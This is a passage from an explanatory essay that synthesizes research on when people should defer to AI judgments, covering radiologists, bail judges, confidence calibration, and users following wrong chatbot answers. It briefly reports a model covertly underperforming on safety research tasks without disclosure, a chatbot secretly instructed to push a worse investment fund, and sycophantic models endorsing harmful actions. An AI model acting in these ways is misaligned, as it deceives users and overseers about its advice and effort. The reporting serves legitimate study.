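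An ideal combination of the radiologists' estimates with the AI's would have been more accurate than the AI alone. Since the radiologists didn't combine them well, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The AI would decide when its probability was close to zero, and radiologists would take many of the uncertain cases, usually without seeing its prediction. Radiologists wouldn't have to choose which cases need human judgment, because that would be determined by a rule based on the AI's output.

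Individual results varied around the averages, and 48 percent of radiologists improved with the AI's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2026 study by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an academic AI model from 2019 in their own experiment, and they did not test whether training or long experience with it would help.

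### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides by bail judges in a large American city. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial or keep them in jail. An algorithm scores the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the scores and can overrule the recommendation, but by law may consider only those risks.

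A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she judges their risks perfectly. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate this by comparing the results of stricter and more lenient judges, because the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random.

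Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to be in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less successful judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race.

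The less successful judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offense while awaiting trial, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who appeared low risk. Bishop and Trout warned about false exceptions of this kind.

Pressure to take more care does not seem to help people tell which recommendations to overrule. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

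The results support different policies for different judges, such as giving more discretion to those whose past overrides worked out well. A court that banned overrides would lose the improvements its best judges make, while one that allowed them freely would let the other judges make many harmful decisions. The best judges would be hard to identify in advance, because their political affiliations and years of experience were similar to those of their colleagues, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

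### Breast cancer screening

Other medical evidence looks more favorable to combining people with AI. A Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists working without it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

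The trial is strong evidence that this way of using AI finds more cancers than the usual method. It does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgments, because it did not test the AI alone. They may have corrected many of the AI's mistakes, or overruled some of its correct warnings and still done better than radiologists without it. The AI also helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so some of the improvement may have come from directing their attention to the right scans.

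The Swedish result is therefore compatible with the results for radiologists reading chest X-rays and for bail judges. A system can help people a great deal, as in Sweden, even if they rarely improve on its answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with and without AI and also measured the AI alone. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who could overrule an algorithm with the algorithm alone.

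### What makes people reject an answer

People do not follow AI advice indiscriminately, but they may reject it for reasons that have little to do with how reliable the system is. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied advice on everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

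In one of their studies, 490 people asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People who saw such answers rated its advice about 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw only good ones. But when the chatbot then gave sensible-looking advice on a new dilemma, it changed the minds of both groups equally.

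In another study, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option in a dilemma, along with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, pushed people slightly toward the opposite choice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer as long as an answer seems good enough and has no obvious warning signs.

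These studies measured persuasion rather than accuracy, since the dilemmas have no agreed answers. On factual questions, people may pay more attention to a system's record, as earlier research found they do with human advisers. But if they judge factual answers by the same test, they will catch absurd answers and miss plausible mistakes. A good system makes few absurd mistakes, so they would miss most of its errors.

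### How to settle it for a given task

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends that organizations run randomized experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. To find out whether people can tell which answers to overrule, the experiment would also have to record every override. Participants would answer each question, see the system's answer, and then give a final answer. But some should see the system's answer from the start, because people who have already given an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

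The researchers would need to find out the right answers without relying on the participants or the system. In medicine, they could use cases where later tests had settled the diagnosis. They should avoid cases where the outcome becomes known only if someone makes a particular decision, which was the difficulty with the jailed defendants.

The system answers every question in the experiment, so the researchers can also score its answers on the same cases without the participants' overrides. On yes-or-no questions, participants are more accurate than the system if more than half of their overrides are right. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, each override should count in proportion to the harm it prevents or causes.

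The experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing someone whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time from someone at 50 percent takes about 200 overrides, by the usual statistical standards. A person who overrules the system in one case out of ten would therefore need to judge about 2,000 cases. Researchers could pool results from many people to evaluate a general policy, but as the bail judges show, a few people may do much better than the average. Researchers should retest anyone who seems to do so on new cases, because the first result may have been luck.

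An experiment could test the suggestion from the reanalysis by randomly giving some participants feedback and explanations. The researchers should also score early and late cases separately, because people may need time to learn where the system goes wrong. If the developer releases a new version of the system, the researchers will have to start the experiment again, because the new version may correctly answer the cases that people had learned to overrule.

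## Can a user know that the system is better on the case at hand?

An experiment of this kind can show that a system is more accurate than its users on the cases tested. All three positions on deference rest on the stronger assumption that a person knows the system is more likely than she is to be right about the question in front of her.

To apply a system's test results to her own question, a user has to assume that her case resembles the test cases in whatever affects accuracy, and that the testers knew the right answers for a fair sample of cases. She also has to assume that whoever runs the system has set it up to give her its best answer. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the system earned its score.

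### The reference class problem

Suppose a system reads 90 percent of lung scans correctly and a doctor reads 75 percent correctly. One patient in 20 has an inherited condition that changes how the lungs look. The doctor still reads 75 percent of these patients' scans correctly, but the system reads only 60 percent of them correctly.

| | Patients | System right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
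| With the condition | 100 | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) |
| Without it | 1,900 | 1,740 (91.6%) | 1,425 (75%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,500 (75%) |

The doctor gets 1,800 patients right if she always defers, and 1,815 if she defers except when a patient has the condition. The exception raises her overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, which would barely show in the hospital's statistics, but it raises the chance of a correct reading for a patient with the condition from 60 to 75 percent.

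The figures of 90 and 60 percent are both correct, and a patient with the condition belongs to both groups. Philosophers call the question of which figure applies to her the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with Alice, who belongs to many groups. We could estimate her chance of dying within a year from the death rate of any of them.

Testing more groups cannot remove the problem completely. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024), which discusses algorithms that score people for risk, shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, the people it gets wrong form a group in which it is miscalibrated. A user can't recognize that group in advance, so she has to work with groups that she can recognize and that someone has tested. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem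 its name, advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics.

Narrow groups are more relevant, but they contain fewer test cases. If the system was right about 60 of 100 patients with the condition, its true accuracy on such patients is probably between 50 and 69 percent, which is clearly worse than the doctor's. If the test included only ten such patients and the system was right about six, its true accuracy could be from 31 to 83 percent, and the doctor couldn't tell whether the system was more accurate than the doctor.

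*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. That may work for an insurer that knows its groups in advance. It helps a doctor less if the patient has the lung condition and is also pregnant, and nobody has tested the system on such patients.

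Even knowing that a patient belongs to a special group is often no reason to stop deferring to the system. The table adds two invented groups to the example.

| What the doctor learns | System right | Doctor right | Better reading to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 90% | 75% | System's |
| The patient has the condition | 60% | 75% | Doctor's |
| She has a form of it that doctors also find hard | 60% | 55% | System's |
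| She is from a group that the system reads slightly less well | 80% | 75% | System's, with less confidence |

The doctor should choose her own judgment over the system's answer only when a fact about the case makes the system less accurate than she is. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a system that is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, using the system's answer may still be better.

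Often the doctor will only suspect the lung condition. If she has to choose between the system's reading and her own, she should choose her own once the chance of the condition passes about 53 percent. Only one patient in 20 has the condition, so to raise the chance that far, a symptom would have to be about 21 times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A vague feeling that the patient is unusual is much weaker evidence than that.

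The system's reading still gives the doctor some evidence when the patient definitely has the condition. If each scan has only two possible readings and the doctor's errors are independent of the system's, she should be about 82 percent sure of her reading when the system agrees and 67 percent sure when it disagrees.

A user's own habits can also create a group of cases on which the system does badly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proves that for any predictor short of the best possible one, there is some way of selectively following it such that it does worse than a single fixed guess on the cases where people follow it. Suppose the doctor consults the system only about scans that look strange to her. If most of those patients have the lung condition, the system will be right in little more than 60 percent of these cases, whatever its overall record.

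### Distribution shift and uneven ability

Distribution shift means that the cases a system is used on differ from those it was tested on, either in kind or in how common each kind is. A change in how common each kind is can change how often a given result is right, even if the system is as accurate on each kind as before. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90 percent of ill people and 90 percent of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, 90 percent of its positive results are right. In a public screening program where one person in 100 is ill, the system still classifies 90 percent of people correctly, but only about 8 percent of its positive results are right.

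In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), who works for the company Toryx, asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The models were right 83 to 89 percent of the time when they had only the documents they needed, but 67.5 to 80.5 percent of the time when they had to search a full folder that also contained irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the lowest score with the short folder but had the second highest with the full one, so a buyer who looked only at the easier test could have picked the wrong model. The question set is small, though, and some of the paper's conclusions depend on how strictly one grades the answers.

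A system's ability can also vary between tasks that look alike to a user. In a separate quiz on reading charts, Sánchez found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92.6 percent of two-step questions correctly but only 67.6 percent of one-step questions. The other five models got every one-step question right. Someone who had watched Gemini handle the two-step questions would reasonably have trusted it on the simpler ones. Lange tells users not to defer to a system outside the domain where it has been validated, but results like these suggest that users may not notice when they have left that domain.

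### Selective labels

Testers can score a system only on cases whose outcomes they know, and past decisions often determine which cases those are. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A bank, for example, learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them.

Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a system correctly predicts whether the applicant repaid in 540 of those 600 cases, an accuracy of 90 percent. Nobody knows whether the other 400 would have repaid, so the system's accuracy on all 1,000 could be anything from 54 to 94 percent. We can infer very little from the 90 percent score about its accuracy on a new applicant who resembles the people the bank used to turn away.

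Training on approved applicants can also make the system's predictions wrong. When an officer lent to someone with a poor credit record, she had often learned something reassuring in the interview. If these borrowers mostly repaid, a system trained on their records but not the interviews may treat a poor credit record as harmless. Few banks or hospitals assign cases almost at random, as the bail courts did, so researchers can seldom estimate the missing outcomes the way Angelova and colleagues did.

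### What a model's confidence tells its users

A user could do without test results for her kind of case if the system's confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong. But the leading models of early 2025 correctly answered fewer than 10 percent of the very hard academic questions in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and their stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 80 percentage points.

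The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on more ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models reported 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, their average confidence was 34.2 percent, but the true chance was 9.6 percent. Across the whole task, models that reason at length before answering averaged 53.5 percent confidence and 54.2 percent accuracy. The others averaged 66.5 percent confidence and 52.8 percent accuracy.

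The most accurate model may not be the best at signaling its mistakes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and graded their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always reporting 25 percent confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a marginally better Brier score, about 0.103. A human volunteer got only 70.5 percent right but scored 0.105, because the volunteer had a good sense of which answers were guesses.

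More recent models show a similar split. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon was best at avoiding wrong answers. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only 4 percent and mostly declined to answer the rest. Developers can train models to decline when they are unsure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that taught a model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on the questions the model knew stayed about the same. Too much of this training would make a model safe but unhelpful.

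A system's stated confidence can be far too high and still help a user compare cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry, estimate its chance of settling each one, and then try. On the 87 that counted, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it settled nine, or 10.3 percent. It settled four of the 17 to which it had given a chance of 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but could not take them as the actual chances of success.

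How much to discount a model's confidence depends heavily on the question. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that look for false or unsupported statements, and found that the dataset accounted for 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15 percent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that on one judgment task, the confidence of five of six leading models carried no useful information about whether they were right. A user who relies on stated confidence therefore faces the reference class problem again, because she needs to know how well that confidence tracks accuracy on questions like hers.

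Kumaran (2026) tested four models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* and found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later commit to its answer or withhold it better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. A user may therefore get a less inflated estimate by pasting the answer into a new chat as if it were her own and asking how likely it is to be right.

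Most people judge an answer by how it sounds and don't ask the system for a numerical confidence estimate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. They were better at judging which answers were right when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, so that an uncertain answer began with an expression of doubt.

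Such wording can still mislead. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models attach higher probabilities than people do to words like "unlikely", so a patient who reads that a side effect is unlikely may assume a smaller risk than the model would estimate if it gave a number. However, users do pick up some signals of accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants were more confident in a model's answers when it was right than when it was wrong.

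### Trusting a system without an explanation

Some philosophers think a user who can't rely on a system's confidence doesn't need to know how it reached its answer. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, the view that a person can be justified in believing a program's result because the program reliably produces true results, even if nobody can follow its calculations. The evidence of reliability they accept includes checks that the program works as intended, tests of whether its results hold under small changes, its history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge behind it.

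Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust, because we also need a reason to trust the method that produces the explanation. Medicine has long relied on results without explanations, and Alex John London has pointed out that doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work before anyone understands how. But Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do, since she still has to consider what would be good for the patient.

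One objection to reliabilism resembles the reference class problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that any belief comes from a process we can describe in many ways, each with its own reliability. In the lung example, we could describe the process as "a reading by this system", which is right 90 percent of the time, or as "a reading by this system of a patient with the condition", which is right 60 percent of the time. Reliabilism needs a way to choose between these descriptions before the doctor can use it to judge whether her belief is justified.

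An explanation can sometimes show which description matters. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. People noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules, even though the asthma rule would have scored well on the old records. A reliabilist can reply that a trial of the model in its intended use could also have exposed the mistake, though perhaps only after it had harmed someone.

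Andrea Ferrario, replying to Durán and Jongsma in 2022, argued for a different kind of openness, in which designers should make public what a system is for, how they turned that goal into a program, and how well it performs. A user could then consider what the system is meant to do as well as how often it succeeds.

### Ability and aim

An accuracy test measures a system's ability when it is asked to do its best, but the answer a user gets also depends on what the company running it has trained or instructed it to do. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) separated these two influences in an experiment on choosing investment funds.

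Participants decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent. Before any growth, a 100-unit purchase would leave (100 − 2) × 0.91, or 89.2 units, in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97, or 91.2 units, in the second. Whatever the index did, the first fund paid more for someone investing 66 units or less, and the second paid more for someone investing above that.

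The researchers secretly instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote either the better or the worse fund. In a third group, another participant gave the advice and earned a commission if the investor followed it.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
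| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore raised that share by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. Its ability was the same in both cases. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99 percent of the time. Disclosing that the bank had a financial interest in the choice did not weaken the chatbot's influence, although investors didn't learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus.

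A score of 99 percent is therefore little use to a customer who doesn't know which fund the bank has told the chatbot to promote. If the chatbot is equally likely to promote either fund, about 61 percent of people who consult it will choose the better one, slightly fewer than without advice. By these figures, consulting it improves people's choices only if it has more than about a 55 percent chance of promoting the better fund.

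Training can also push a system toward pleasing its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with an affirming chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a system serves them well.

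Hidden differences in effort can arise even without such commercial or social pressures. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a model did worse work under one framing of matched tasks than under another and did not disclose the difference.

### What users, employers and regulators can check

A user can rarely work out how accurate a system is on her kind of case, but she can often check the answer itself. In the fund experiment, four short calculations would have shown which fund was better. For answers that depend on documents, Sánchez recommends receipts (links from each claim to the passage that supports it) because a person can check them before signing. A user can also find out who runs the system and whether they profit from her choice, and ask whether her case has a feature the system's makers warn about.

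An employer can test the system on its own recent cases, keep separate scores for groups that might be difficult, and have staff answer the same questions without help. These tests would have revealed the problem with the lung condition if the hospital had seen enough such patients. The employer can also record the system's confidence alongside its answers, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) urges researchers to do. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* points out, it can compare the average prediction for a large group with what happened to that group, and a mismatch proves that the system is wrong somewhere. The employer cannot measure whether 90 percent was the right probability for one patient. A bank can reduce the problem of selective labels by lending small amounts to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though it will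 lose some of the money.

A regulator can demand information that neither users nor most employers can see, such as the instructions a company gives its chatbot and the payments it receives for recommendations. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg said that transparency about the use of AI was not enough, and that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits. An auditor could copy the fund experiment by putting the same questions to the company's live chatbot and to the underlying model with neutral instructions, then comparing the answers. Nobody could do this for everything people ask a general chatbot, so a regulator would have to start with questions about matters such as fund fees and drug doses, where bad advice can do serious harm and the right answer is easy to establish.

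## Do people know when and why they deferred?

An audit can show whether an AI system deserves deference, but not whether a particular user deferred to it or knows that she did. If the system turns out to be faulty, she needs to know which of her beliefs came from it so that she can reconsider them. She may not know when she deferred because she mistakes the system's answer for her own. Or she may know that she deferred but be wrong about why, thinking that the system's good arguments persuaded her when its confident tone did.

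### Three experiments with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, about each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The three experiments, including a small online replication, had 1,372 participants, who gave 9,593 answers.

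The first experiment was a laboratory study of 359 people. About a third of them had no chatbot, and the rest consulted one on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' answers that were right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Chatbot's answers that participants followed after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The accuracy figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. People with the chatbot reported more confidence in their answers, averaging 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for those without it. People whose chatbot had been wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

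In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on the puzzle without the chatbot and from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on the others. The limit had no reliable effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot followed 67.4 percent of its right answers and 72.3 percent of its wrong ones. Those who used it at least twice got 71.3 percent of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

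The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and was told after each puzzle whether its answer was right. People in this group overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent, so they were more selective about which answers to follow.

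Participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they had little chance to learn from the feedback. Each person could consult the chatbot on six puzzles, and it was wrong on about three. If people consulted it half the time, as in the earlier experiments, a typical participant saw only one or two wrong answers.

Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to be misled by it, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely.

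### What following a wrong answer shows

On average, participants usually did better with the chatbot than without it, although half of its answers were wrong, so these results are weaker evidence against deference than they seem. The table averages the puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

| | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 51.3% | +5.5 |
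| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 |

The figures for people without the chatbot in Studies 2 and 3 come from one puzzle per person, so those differences are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because a person who copied every answer from the chatbot would be right half the time, slightly more often than most groups were alone. Shaw and Nave had unintentionally given most participants a slightly more accurate system. Only the people with money and feedback were clearly more accurate than the chatbot, and they gained nothing from having it.

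The chatbot's wrong answers also did less damage than one might expect from how often people followed them, because many people would have given the same answers anyway. In Study 1, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it in 79.8 percent of those cases, so they followed a wrong answer on 42 percent of all such puzzles. Yet accuracy on these puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than without the chatbot. On balance, then, only about a third of the wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one, and most of the rest confirmed a mistake they would have made anyway.

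The rise in confidence is more worrying. In Study 1, confidence rose by 11.7 points and accuracy by 5.5, so people who were already overconfident became more so. The gap was smaller in Study 3, where participants rated each answer separately. Confidence was 4.7 points higher with the chatbot, and accuracy, averaged over both groups, was about 3.4 points higher. But people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, although their accuracy was 74.4 percent when it was right and 37.7 percent when it was wrong. Still, the answers they were surer of were more often right.

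None of this shows whether people knew they had deferred. Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from how people behaved when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Following the chatbot's answer counted as surrender, and overriding it with the right answer counted as offloading. By this measure, 73.2 percent of these cases were surrender and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

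Shaw and Nave's scoring can misclassify people. It counts someone as having surrendered if she works through the chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer and finds it convincing, even though she has not surrendered by their own definition. It also misses people who surrender by copying a right answer without reading the explanation, because it covers only wrong answers.

The listed outcomes are accuracy, use of the chat, following or overriding, and confidence. None of these measures whether participants thought an answer was their own. Since participants had to open a chat window and ask, most presumably knew a minute later that they had consulted a chatbot. They may have been less sure whether they had checked its answer.

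Higher confidence isn't evidence that they had lost track either. A person who knowingly adopts an answer from a source she thinks is right 80 percent of the time should be 80 percent confident in it. To find out whether she mistakes the chatbot's knowledge for her own, a researcher would also have to ask her how likely she would have been to get it right alone.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who keep track of what they know will sometimes decline to answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about films, such as what color the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say that they didn't know or leave the answer blank. In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. The table shows how often people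 declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money | AI, with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored chatbot answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence rated after each answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payments at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: chatbot's answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

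Access to the chatbot nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers every time, even when people hadn't asked for its answer. This would have been an improvement if the chatbot had usually been right, but Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Without money at stake, people with the chatbot got 9.2 percent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. Some people with the chatbot must have given up right answers that they knew or could have guessed.

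The choice of questions therefore means that people did not stop declining because the chatbot had made them better informed, but they may still have reasonably expected its answers to be right. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so people used to models like these had some reason to believe the chatbot's answers.

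If she did believe it, answering was sensible, because with 10 cents to win or lose, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In the second experiment, participants with the chatbot and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, but only 17 percent of their answers were right. They lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without the chatbot. Their mistake was believing the chatbot too readily, which led them to answer.

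The money did make people warier. They consulted the chatbot on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got more right. In the fourth experiment, where everyone in the AI groups saw the chatbot's answers, money doubled their accuracy from 7 to 14 percent but had no effect on the accuracy of people without the chatbot. This is probably because people overrode the chatbot more often when money was at stake.

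Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, a low rate of "I don't know" will no longer be a sign of trouble by itself, and researchers would have to ask whether people knew they were relying on the AI.

### Noticing influence as it happens

Some researchers have asked people directly whether an AI influenced them. In two experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026) had 2,582 people write about social issues, some with an autocomplete tool that suggested text favoring one side. In a survey afterwards, the opinions of those who used the tool had moved toward that side. Most of them did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that the tool had influenced them.

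The tool had more influence than similar suggestions that people only read, so the new information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think part of it comes from people working the suggested views into their own writing. A person who accepts a suggestion in the middle of a sentence never sees it as advice, and she has no separate AI answer to compare with what she would have written.

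People can also misjudge how much clearly labeled text influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments. Participants rated how likely they were to buy each product before seeing either source, after the first, and after the second, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings. Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they were.

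Participants underrated the AI summary's influence much more often than they overrated it. In 67.4 percent of cases, their ranking matched the source that had moved them more. In 27.8 percent, the summary had moved them more but they ranked the reviews higher, and in 4.8 percent, the reviews had moved them more but they ranked the summary higher.

However, people may find one source more helpful but be influenced more by another. The summaries had much more effect on people who saw them first. A shopper might form an opinion from the summary, find useful details in the reviews that support it, and reasonably call the reviews more helpful. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so other researchers should repeat it and ask directly about influence.

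In another experiment, people did notice when an AI influenced them more. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances, without changing the evidence or recommendation. Tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. Participants who received tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, although they didn't rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy.

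The setup may have helped participants notice the AI's influence. They had committed to a first ranking of the stocks, which stayed on the screen beside the AI's ranking during the conversation, and they could still read the conversation when they ranked the stocks again. People using autocomplete had no record of what they would have written without it. This suggests that people recognize influence more easily when they can see their own first answer next to the AI's, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

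People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are somewhat informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variance in how often they followed the advice. A researcher could use such reports to compare groups, but not to identify which answers someone took from the AI.

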